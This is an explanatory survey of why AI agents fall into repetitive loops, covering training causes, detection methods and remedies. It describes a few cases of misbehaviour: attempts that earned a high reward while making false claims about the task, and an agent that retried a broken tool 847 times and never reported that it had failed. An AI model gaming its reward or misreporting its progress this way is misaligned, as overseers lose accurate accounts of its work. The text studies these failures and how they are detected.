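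A small preference of this kind can have a large effect over many training updates. For example, if each update raised the odds of a creature word by a hypothetical 2%, the odds would be 2.75 times as high after 51 updates, a rise of 175%.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. This is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of response.

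The model's outputs can also become training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, the sample answers that a model learns to imitate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was off.

OpenAI's explanation is a chain of several links, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

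| Link | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | – |
| The reward made the words more common | Mentions rose during training with the Nerdy instructions | That the reward caused the rise |
| The habit spread to other settings | A similar proportional rise without the instructions | That it spread from the Nerdy training |
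| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | That this data increased the habit |

Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would test the second and third links directly. OpenAI does not report such a test, but the reward is still the most likely cause, because it favoured these words and the rise occurred while it was in use.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. The drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because withdrawing the personality removed its instructions but did not retrain the model. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex to avoid such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction's list of creatures, which appears in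 The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, includes raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the model's mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

The instruction only suppresses the habit. OpenAI even published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back.

### When the reward contradicts the reasoning

Training can also reward a wrong answer, which seems to explain some of the answer thrashing described earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from training in which the model correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 cm². It then wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again, many times. At one point it suggested that a demon had possessed it, and it eventually gave 48 as its final answer.

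The answer key listed 48 instead of the correct answer, 24, so training gave a higher reward to attempts that ended in 48. The model had apparently memorized 48 but could still calculate 24, and the two answers conflicted.

Two analyses of the model's internal activity support this explanation. Anthropic traced the "48" the model wrote to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. It also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's hidden states in words. For a token in the problem statement, the oracle's description included "the standard answer is 48".

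The self-reinforcement effect may prolong the loop as copies of "48" accumulate, but it can't have started the loop, because the feature was active before the model had written any of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview now suggests that any memorized sequence can cause thrashing, not only a wrong answer. Models also thrash on variable names in code, which a wrong answer key can't explain. The evidence for this broader cause is weaker, because it comes from the variety of cases rather than from tracing the memorized sequence inside the model.

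Emotions are a less likely cause. Across 40 cases, the model's internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when it first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it was stuck and fell when it recovered. If they had caused the first error, they should have risen before it. They could still help keep the loop going.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, and expects it to be rare in ordinary use. Repeating the training with corrected answer keys would show how much of the thrashing comes from errors in the keys.

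### When only the final result counts

Rewarding only the final outcome is the simplest way to avoid rewarding the wrong behavior along the way, but it provides no direct signal about which steps were useful.

A common training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

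Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With an outcome-only reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The successful attempts then have an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. If a successful attempt included six pointless repeats of one search, training reinforces those repeats as strongly as the step that solved the task.

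Over many attempts, GRPO penalizes repeats only if attempts that contain them fail more often than other attempts at the same task. This may be true to some extent. In the *DeLoop* study, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its runs with a loop and 68% of its runs without one. Some of that gap could exist because harder tasks cause more loops, and that part would not appear between attempts at the same task.

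Very hard tasks may provide no training signal. If an agent has a 2% chance of success, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time. Their rewards are then identical, so every advantage is zero, and training does not distinguish an attempt in which the agent repeated itself until the time limit from one that nearly solved the task.

The DeLoop paper compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, the set of tool-use tasks mentioned earlier. The paper's own method uses cases where the agent escaped a loop. It trains the model to prefer the first different, non-repeating call over the repeated call that came before it.

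| Training | Tasks with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Imitating successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Preferring successful runs to failed ones | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
| GRPO with a penalty for each repeated call | 15.0% | – | – |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Training on outcomes reduced loops, but it left more than twice as many as the direct penalty did. In the last row, DeLoop removed most of the loops, yet success rose by less than one percentage point. Most of this model's repetition apparently wasted steps without changing the outcome. A reward based on outcomes can't penalize that, which may explain the difference. DeLoop raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, so an outcome reward could penalize more of that model's repetition.

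Rewarding only success also gives an agent no reason to stop trying. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, while failure and an honest report that the task is impossible both earn 0. If another attempt has any chance $p$ of succeeding, its expected reward is $p$, which is more than the 0 for giving up. If each attempt carries a penalty of $c$, stopping becomes the better choice once $p$ falls below $c$.

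In one transcript from Anthropic's Mythos Preview tests, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. A reward based only on outcomes would encourage this kind of persistence, though Anthropic does not attribute the behavior to one.

One remedy is to judge each step separately. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty and Guo (2026) penalize any action whose result duplicates an earlier result, and report fewer repetitive loops and invalid actions. But this also penalizes useful repetition, such as checking again whether a file has finished downloading.

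Rewards for single steps can also make an agent worse. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an agent on customer-service tasks with poorly designed rewards for each turn lowered its performance by up to 14 percentage points. The researchers got better results by first using data from real runs to check which rewards distinguished good behaviour from bad.

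### The Echo Trap

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's attempts more and more alike. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on simple games and a simulated online shop. In the games, performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In one game, the agent chose between two options with different risks and payoffs, named after professions such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". Early in training, the agent reasoned about the names in varied ways, but later it used the same phrases almost every time. The researchers call this the Echo Trap.

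Training creates a feedback loop through the agent's weights. The agent trains on its own attempts, so a template that succeeds early becomes more probable and makes up more of the next batch. Once all attempts at a task are alike, they tend to earn the same reward. Their advantages then shrink towards zero, and the reward gives the agent no incentive to try something else.

An agent that reasons from a fixed template, whatever it sees, is less likely to notice that its last action failed. Using a template is not itself a loop within a single run, since the agent could use it once and finish.

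A sharp drop in the spread of rewards can be an early sign that the average reward will collapse. On Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid, the researchers also used PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. The spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

They used this warning sign to select training tasks, keeping those on which the agent's rewards varied most between attempts. PPO training on Frozen Lake remained stable for about 100 steps with all tasks and for 140 steps with the 75% whose rewards varied most. With the top 50%, it did not collapse. Selecting tasks this way helped GRPO less than PPO.

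The study also shows that an agent's reasoning can get shorter when the reward depends on the outcome. Over 200 training steps, its average length fell from 66 to 18 tokens in the professions game and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Shorter reasoning may just be more efficient, but the researchers also found high-reward attempts with incoherent reasoning or false claims about the game, which a reward for success could not penalize.

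### Varied words with the same content

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes "template collapse", in which an agent varies its wording while ignoring its task. For example, an agent might respond to every Sokoban puzzle with a new paragraph about planning carefully and avoiding mistakes, but never mention where the boxes are. Entropy, a common measure of variety in training, can miss this problem.

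If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the agent's reasoning, the total variety of its reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The last term measures how much responses to the same input vary, which is what entropy metrics usually track. The other term, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while the last term stays high.

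The researchers use a matching test to estimate how much the model's reasoning depends on its input. They calculate how probable the model would find a piece of reasoning under each input in a batch. If the true input usually gives the highest probability, the reasoning depends on the input. If the agent uses the same template for 64 inputs, the test identifies the true input only 1 time in 64. Across training runs, one version of this measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

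According to *RAGEN-2*, a weak reward signal makes a model respond to different tasks in increasingly similar ways. Training usually includes extra terms that keep the model close to its original version or keep its output varied, and these terms push in the same way whatever the task. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward has little influence, so the extra terms dominate and the model's responses gradually lose what was specific to each task.

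To test this, the researchers sorted Sokoban tasks by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the most variation, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The mutual information measure fell from 0.95 in the top quarter to 0.73 in the bottom one.

The results show that varied rewards matter, but they don't show that the extra terms cause the damage. An agent trained on tasks with almost identical rewards has little to learn from, with or without those terms. Changing the strength of the terms had relatively little effect on the mutual information, which also counts against the researchers' explanation. However, the 2025 study found that removing one of the terms helped keep training stable.

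Selecting tasks with varied rewards helped again, whatever the exact mechanism. On Sokoban, it raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6% and the mutual information measure from 0.83 to 1.80. Average success also improved for every algorithm and model tested, although most of the models were small and some individual scores fell.

In a variation on the method, the researchers kept every task but trained only on each task's best and worst attempts. Success rose to 16.8%, while the mutual information measure fell to 0.20. An agent can therefore get better at a task while its reasoning depends less on what it sees, at least by this measure.

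The selection method works only if differences in reward reflect differences in behaviour. When the researchers made Frozen Lake more random, the method's advantage disappeared at 80–100% randomness because luck determined most of the rewards.

Reinforcement learning can also damage the format of an agent's tool calls. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes this damage to training that makes control tokens, which mark the structure of a call, too likely. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training was more stable and effective than applying both at once.

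## How loops are detected

Hou and colleagues look for endless loops in source code before an agent runs, but many loops appear only while the model is running. The simplest way to detect these is to compare the model's text or tool calls with earlier ones, which takes almost no compute. Other detectors check whether the task has progressed, or examine the model's hidden states for signs that a loop is coming.

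### Repeated text

Google's open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a detector that divides the model's output into overlapping chunks of a fixed size and calculates a hash of each (Google, 2025). A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash and different texts almost never do, so comparing hashes is a fast way to find copies. The detector reports a loop when the same chunk has appeared a set number of times and the copies are, on average, at most five chunk lengths apart.

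The distance limit prevents false alarms from phrases that a long answer uses occasionally, but it also makes the detector miss loops with a long cycle. If each chunk had 50 characters, the limit would be 250, and the detector would catch a repeated sentence of 200 characters but not a repeated paragraph of 400. The detector also switches off inside code blocks, where repetition is common, so it would miss a model that writes the same function over and over. It misses rumination too, as does any method that compares exact text.

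### Repeated tool calls

For tool calls, a harness can calculate a hash $h(c_t)$ of each call $c_t$ and count how often it occurs among the last $w$ calls. It raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit $m$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[h(c_i) = h(c_t)] \ge m.$$

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses this rule with $w = 20$ and $m = 3$, applied to a hash of each call's tool name and arguments. Older safeguards often counted calls to the same type of tool, so they could not distinguish reading ten different files from reading one file ten times.

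The window limits which cycles the rule can catch. If an agent repeats a cycle of $L$ different calls, the $m$-th copy of a call comes $(m-1)L$ steps after the first. Both fit into the window only if

$$(m-1)L + 1 \le w.$$

The table applies this to four detectors. One is from *loop_detection.go* in the source code of Crush, an open-source coding agent. Another, from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), counts only unbroken streaks of the same call.

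| Detector | What it compares | Alarm | Longest cycle it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* | Tool and arguments | 3 copies in 20 calls | 9 calls |
| Khanal and colleagues | Tool and arguments | 3 copies in 6 steps | 2 calls |
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Tool and arguments | 5 copies in a row | 1 call |
| Crush | Tool, arguments and result | 6 copies in 10 steps | 1 call |

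Crush doesn't detect a loop when an agent alternates between two calls forever, because each call appears five times in every ten steps and the code requires more than five.

A wider window catches longer cycles but also flags more legitimate work. A coding agent that edits a file and then runs the tests, three times in a row, makes the same test call three times in six steps. A rule that compares only tools and arguments flags this, even if each edit fixed a bug. Crush avoids this by including the result in the hash, because the test output changes when a bug is fixed. But if the output includes the time the tests took, every result is different and the rule can miss a real loop.

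OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, the documentation for part of another open-source coding agent, lists separate rules for several kinds of loop. The detector looks at everything since the user's last message and flags:

- the same action with the same result, at least four times
- the same action leading to an error, at least three times
- at least three messages in a row from the agent, without user input or meaningful progress
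- two pairs of action and result that alternate for at least six cycles
- repeated errors because the context window is full.

The documentation demonstrates the detector with an agent told to list the files in a folder five times in a row. After the fourth time, the detector flags the agent as stuck, although it is doing what the user asked. The rules can also miss real loops. OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its call, so an agent that repeats a call with a newly worded reason may appear to be doing something new. Gemini-3-Flash reworded its reason when it repeated its failed search about John Schlesinger.

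An agent can also reword the call itself. ZeroClaw Labs' *Module loop_detector*, the documentation for an open-source agent, describes a rule that flags an agent when it has called one tool at least five times with different arguments and received an identical result each time. The rule would catch a series of reworded searches that all find nothing, but it could also flag an agent that saves five different files and gets the reply "OK" after each one.

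### How many repeats should it take?

*DeLoop* counts even one repeated call with the same result as a loop. For all six Qwen3 and Gemini models, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one, at an average of 59.5% compared with 33.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 12% of runs without one. A repeated call is therefore a useful warning, but stopping Gemini 3.1 Pro at the first one would end many runs that would have succeeded.

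The harness needs to keep its own record of past calls, because a memory summary may remove them from the model's context. In one test, DeLoop reconstructed 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act after such a summary. The model repeated the agent's latest call in 3.3% of samples when the context included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when they were removed.

Summaries also made loops more common over whole runs. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks with its full history, 57.3% when the harness summarized anything over 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. A detector that reads the harness's log still works when the history has been summarized, but asking the model whether it has made a call before may not.

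### Steps that mean the same thing

A harness can use a second language model to detect steps that repeat in different words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for agents that keep submitting answers. If an agent submits at least three times in a row without using another tool, the harness sends these answers to GPT-4o mini to check whether they are equivalent, and ends the run if they are. This needs only one call to a small model, but it can't detect a loop that occurs before the agent submits anything.

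Gemini CLI uses a model to check stretches of an agent's work for loops. In early 2026, it was wrongly flagging agents that made the same change to many files. The developer SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this to several faults. The checking model received only recent turns, without the user's request, so it couldn't determine whether the user had asked for repetitive work. Its instructions also didn't mention comparing tool-call arguments, so edits to different files looked alike.

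The new version gives the model the request and instructions to compare file names, line numbers and content. The first check now happens at turn 40 instead of turn 30, and the default interval between checks is 10 turns instead of 3. At the default intervals, a run of 100 turns now has 7 checks instead of 24.

Fewer checks save money and reduce false alarms, but a loop can continue for longer before the next check. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a normal run would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm with 24 checks and 13% with 7. SandyTao520 doesn't report how often the old or new version was wrong.

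A model can also look for loops in a finished run. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) gives a model the full record and asks it to list the steps where the agent was stuck and explain why. The prompt defines an agent as stuck if it "failed to make meaningful progress for several steps", which covers far more than repeated calls. But the model must decide what counts as meaningful progress, so two models could disagree about the same run.

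### Has anything changed?

Instead of judging what the agent says or does, a detector can compare the state of the task before and after. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through the states of the environment. A cycle is a stretch of the path that returns to its starting state:

$$s_i, a_i, \dots, a_{j-1}, s_j, \qquad \text{with } s_i = s_j.$$

An agent may have a good reason to return to an earlier state, such as trying another route after a dead end. *TIDE* therefore counts a loop only when the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. By this rule, the agent that kept opening and closing the microwave was in a loop from its second round.

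The same method would catch the coding agent that keeps switching between an empty list and a "none" value. Its error messages alternate, but every second edit restores an earlier version of the file, so a hash of the whole project would match an earlier hash.

For agents that operate a phone or a computer, a loop detector can use the screen as a proxy for the state. The open-source assistant zeptoclaw stores hashes of the last eight screens and treats three unchanged screens in a row as a sign that the agent may be stuck. This takes almost no computation. However, the check can wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a slow page to load, and it can miss a loop when a visible clock changes the screen, unless the software excludes the clock from the hash.

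State checks also measure change rather than progress. An agent that reads 20 files before making its first edit may have learned a lot without changing anything, while an agent that keeps writing useless scripts changes the project at every step. A count of passing tests or completed records is a better measure of progress, but many tasks have no such count. Outside a simulator, a harness can also rarely observe the full state of a task.

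### Entropy can point either way

A detector can also use entropy to look for unusual levels of variety or uncertainty in the agent's choices. Some researchers treat a rise in entropy as the warning sign, and others a fall.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on tasks of different lengths and looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent goes from coherent work to looping, contradicting itself or inventing results. To detect them, they calculated the entropy of the distribution of tools across the agent's last five calls.

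A meltdown begins at the first step where the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. The table illustrates this with entropy in both bits and nats, which use natural logarithms.

| Last five calls | Nats | Bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search five times | 0 | 0 | No |
| Edit, test, edit, test, edit | 0.67 | 0.97 | No |
| Search, search, read, read, edit | 1.05 | 1.52 | No |
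| List files, read, edit, test, test | 1.33 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 1.61 | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls to exceed the threshold. A loop that uses only one tool has an entropy of zero, so this measure can never detect it. The fourth row exceeds the threshold but could be an ordinary bug fix.

Meltdowns were most common on the longest tasks, which take a person at least two hours. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these two models also had the highest average scores on those tasks. Four weaker models had no meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes get out of control. One example they give is a model that calls the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. But repeating one tool would lower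 the entropy, because the measure counts tools and ignores arguments. The harness also already ended runs in which the model made the same call with identical arguments three times in six steps.

A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider variety of tools. The 19% figure is therefore not a rate of looping and may include many healthy runs. Comparing the success rates of flagged and unflagged runs by the same model on the same tasks would show whether the measure detects problems.

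In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues treat a fall in entropy as the warning sign of a loop. Entropy here means the model's uncertainty about each action, which they calculate from the probabilities of its tokens. In agents that later looped, this uncertainty started to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

The researchers use a Mann–Whitney U test to decide whether a fall in entropy is large enough to matter, comparing recent actions with actions from runs that did not loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent value is lower. Suppose the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The recent value is lower in eight of the nine pairs. If both groups came from the same distribution, the recent value would still be lower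 in at least eight pairs 10% of the time, so three values are not enough for a reliable alarm. The test also assumes that the values are independent, but consecutive actions in one run usually resemble each other, which can make a fall look more significant than it is.

This method needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't make available. It may also flag routine work, since an agent correctly copying a hundred records should be predictable too.

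The two measures can give different results for the same run. An agent might list the files, read one, edit it and run the tests, using a variety of tools with little uncertainty about each choice. An agent that keeps repeating one search has low entropy by both measures.

Entropy can be high before a loop and drop as the loop begins. In the LoopBench study by Zenghao Duan and colleagues, the words "But" and "Wait" became very frequent before a loop, and they appeared where the next word was hard to predict. An alarm triggered by the later drop in entropy therefore detects the loop only as it begins.

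### Early warning from hidden states

Simple classifiers can use a model's hidden states to detect a loop that has already started. Duan and colleagues trained such classifiers on the hidden states of two models, and all of them distinguished looping from normal text with more than 99% accuracy. This accuracy is unsurprising, because the hidden states become almost identical from one cycle to the next.

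Less obvious repetition is somewhat harder to detect. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 label reasoning chains by whether they went in circles without progress. Probes that read the hidden states of three Qwen3.5 models matched these labels in 87–91.5% of cases on a balanced test set. A simple probe did almost as well as more advanced ones. The researchers conclude that the last token's hidden state usually already contains the information needed.

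Predicting a loop before any sentence repeats is harder still. Duan and colleagues used one of their classifiers for this. At the end of each sentence $i$, they average the hidden states of its tokens in the last layer, which gives a vector $h_i$, and calculate a score

$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A positive score means that the sentence looks more like looping text than normal text. Single sentences often get a high score by chance, so the method adds up the scores over time with a cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM):

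$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

The reference value $r$ is the average score in runs that don't loop. In normal text, the differences from $r$ tend to cancel out, and the maximum keeps the sum from going below zero. If the scores stay above $r$, the sum grows. The alarm goes off only if the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. This is called the persistence condition.

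This invented example uses $r = 0.2$, a threshold of 2 and a persistence of three sentences.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $x_i$ | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Sum $S_i$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Sentence 2 has the highest score, but sentence 3 almost cancels it. The scores stay high from sentence 4 onward. The sum passes 2 at sentence 6, and the alarm goes off at sentence 8.

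The researchers tested this on eight models. For each model, they used at least 50 runs with statement loops and 50 without. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before the first repetition.

| | With persistence | Without persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Loops caught early | 64–76% | 72–86% |
| False alarms in normal runs | 24–34% | 40–62% |
| Average warning, in tokens | about 1,300–1,900 | about 1,500–2,300 |

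The persistence condition misses a few more loops but prevents many false alarms. The remaining warning time, about 37 to 51 sentences, is long enough for a harness to intervene.

False alarms are still much more common than the design suggests. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in a separate set of normal runs. With 50 such runs from the same source as the test runs, a new normal run should exceed even their highest sum only about 2% of the time (1 in 51). A rate of 24–34% means that the test runs differed from those runs or that the threshold didn't work as described.

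The method also needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and each model needs its own classifier and settings. The researchers excluded number loops, because a calculation may require repeated digits. They tested the method only on LoopBench, whose tasks are designed to provoke loops.

### When most alarms are false

Half of the runs in that test contained a loop, but in ordinary use loops may be much rarer. This makes a large difference to how far anyone can trust an alarm. Take Phi-4-reasoning, for which the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms in 28% of normal runs, and suppose that 5% of all runs loop. Out of 1,000 runs:

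- 50 loop, and the detector catches 37 of them
- 950 don't loop, and the detector flags 266 of them anyway.

Only 37 of the 303 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs loop, the share of correct alarms is

$$P(\text{loop} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.74\,\pi}{0.74\,\pi + 0.28\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The next table applies this formula to several rates of looping. The last three rates come from agents, on which the detector might perform differently, so the results are only an illustration.

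| Runs that loop | Example | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Invented | 1% |
| 5% | Invented | 12% |
| 13.7% | Qwen3-Coder-30B as a terminal agent, from Keyu Duan and colleagues | 30% |
| 26.7% | Klear-8B-SFT as a terminal agent, from the same study | 49% |
| 57.3% | Qwen3-8B with memory summaries, from *DeLoop* | 78% |

The same detector can therefore be useful for a small model that often loops but nearly useless for a strong model that rarely does. At a 5% looping rate, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 28% to about 4% for half of its alarms to be correct.

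Having a language model review each flagged run can help. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real loops and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 33 real loops and about 27 false alarms remain, so 56% of the confirmed alarms are right. The reviewer reads only 303 runs instead of 1,000. But an early warning comes before the text has started to repeat, so the reviewer may find nothing wrong and dismiss a correct alarm. Waiting for clearer evidence uses up the time gained by the early warning.

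### Fixations and slow drift

An agent can have a fixation and still pass all of these checks. In the invented example of the missing Monday sales, the agent held on to the same false belief even though it never needed to repeat a call and its results kept changing.

To catch this, a detector would have to track the agent's beliefs as well as its actions. The harness could store each important belief with the tool result that first supported it, and a separate model could compare the belief with later results. In the sales example, the model would receive the belief "Monday's data is lost", the query with the wrong year, and the rows that the agent found later. This would take much more computation than comparing hashes, since any later result could be relevant to any earlier belief.

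Detecting a fixation on a goal calls for comparing the agent's current actions with the user's latest instructions. Gemini CLI's check includes the original request, but the user may have changed the task since then.

Slow thematic drift is hard to detect because each message is close to the one before it. A conversation can move from philosophy to gratitude to blank messages without any single step looking unusual. A detector therefore has to compare each message with a fixed point, such as the assigned task. The cumulative-sum rule works well for small changes that persist. If a measure of distance from the task averages 0.2 in normal work and rises to 0.25, each turn adds the 0.05 excess to the sum, which reaches a threshold of 2 after 40 turns. This distance is hard to interpret because an agent that starts with a broken login page and ends up repairing a database has moved far from its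 first topic, possibly for good reasons.

Some themes are visible only across many conversations. One goblin in a metaphor would look unremarkable in a check of a single run, and OpenAI's evidence came from comparing word counts across many responses. Developers could run such comparisons routinely, but they would have to look for any word or subject that had become more common, because they wouldn't know in advance which one to search for.

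## How loops are broken and prevented

To break a loop it has detected, the harness has to change something the loop depends on, such as how tokens are sampled, the text the model reads, the files the agent works on, or the evidence the agent has. Each remedy changes only some of these.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness | The choice of the next token | The repeated history | Controlled tests |
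| Blocking a repeated call | The available options | The history, and the reason for the call | Controlled tests |
| Rewriting or clearing the history | What the model reads | Files and saved notes | Controlled tests, mixed results |
| Returning to a checkpoint | The history and the files | Sent emails and other outside effects | Controlled tests |
| Handing over to another model | Which model makes the next choice | The history and any permanent damage | Controlled tests |
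| A critic | The history, by adding advice | False information that the critic also reads | Controlled tests, mixed results |
| Clearer tool results and stopping conditions | The agent's evidence | The model's habits | Mostly engineers' experience |
| Limits on calls, time and money | When the run ends | The unfinished task | Mostly engineers' experience |

### More randomness or a shorter history

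Keyu Duan and colleagues, who used falling entropy as an early warning, also compared two responses to it in terminal agents. They either raised the temperature or replaced the history with a summary. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

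Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops in both models, but the researchers prefer summaries because summaries better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Neither method stopped most loops. A higher temperature leaves the repeated actions in the context and, as in the maze experiments, does little to help the agent with a hard step. A summary removes the repeated text but can keep the mistaken belief that led to it.

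### Why recording a failure can cause a repeat

Most harnesses add a failed call and its error message to the history, so that the model can learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this works. For a failed call $a$, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log P(a \mid \text{before the failure}) - \log P(a \mid \text{after it}),$$

which is positive if recording the failure makes the call less likely. It was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On average, each token of the failed call became 2.8 times as likely. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it comes from the presence of the call in the context.

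Gumaan then ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 simulated office tasks with six harnesses, using greedy decoding and at most six steps per task.

| Harness | Runs ending in a loop | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard history | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 17% | 24% | 58% |
| Failed step deleted | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 8% | 16% | 33% |
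| Failed call blocked during generation | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Description and blocking | 4% | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step was the worst option because it restores the context that led to the failure, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. A description such as "attempt 1 failed: an argument was badly formatted" changes the context without giving the model a call to copy.

The methods that reduced repetition most did not increase the number of tasks solved. Many of this small model's failures had other causes, such as writing prose where the harness expected a call. The instruction not to repeat calls increased the number of tasks solved by four. Its effect on repetition is unclear from these runs, but it had almost no effect in the separate probability measurements. Larger models within a family showed a weaker effect, so these figures provide little evidence about today's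 leading agents.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about deleting failures. It assumes that a clean attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and that an attempt with a failure in its context succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. After $K$ attempts, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{clean}} = 1-(1-p_0)^K, \qquad P_{\text{contaminated}} = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

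With the paper's values for software tasks, $p_0 = 0.761$, $p_1 = 0.113$ and $K = 3$, the formula gives a success rate of 98.6% for clean restarts and 81.2% for contaminated retries. But it assumes that clean attempts are independent. If greedy decoding makes them identical, the second and third add nothing and success stays at 76.1%, lower than with contaminated retries. Even with random sampling, 98.6% is probably too high, because tasks the agent has already failed once are likely to be harder than average.

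### Resets that keep notes or files

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. Automatic summaries kept the context from overflowing, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness told the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. The evidence for this fix is the developers' experience rather than a controlled comparison.

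A reset can carry an unchecked guess forward as fact. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent can clear its own history, and the harness then gives it the user's request, its saved memory and a checkpoint of the task. The new prompt includes an instruction to trust the saved memory. In the invented example of the missing Monday sales, the reset would carry over "Known: Monday's data is lost" along with that instruction. Labels that separate checked facts from guesses, like those in Opus 4.7's notes, would make the reset safer.

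In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested a reset that kept the agent's files. On four bug-fixing tasks, their agent often got stuck sending badly formatted tool calls. After three such calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation and restarted the agent with the original task and a short summary of its file changes.

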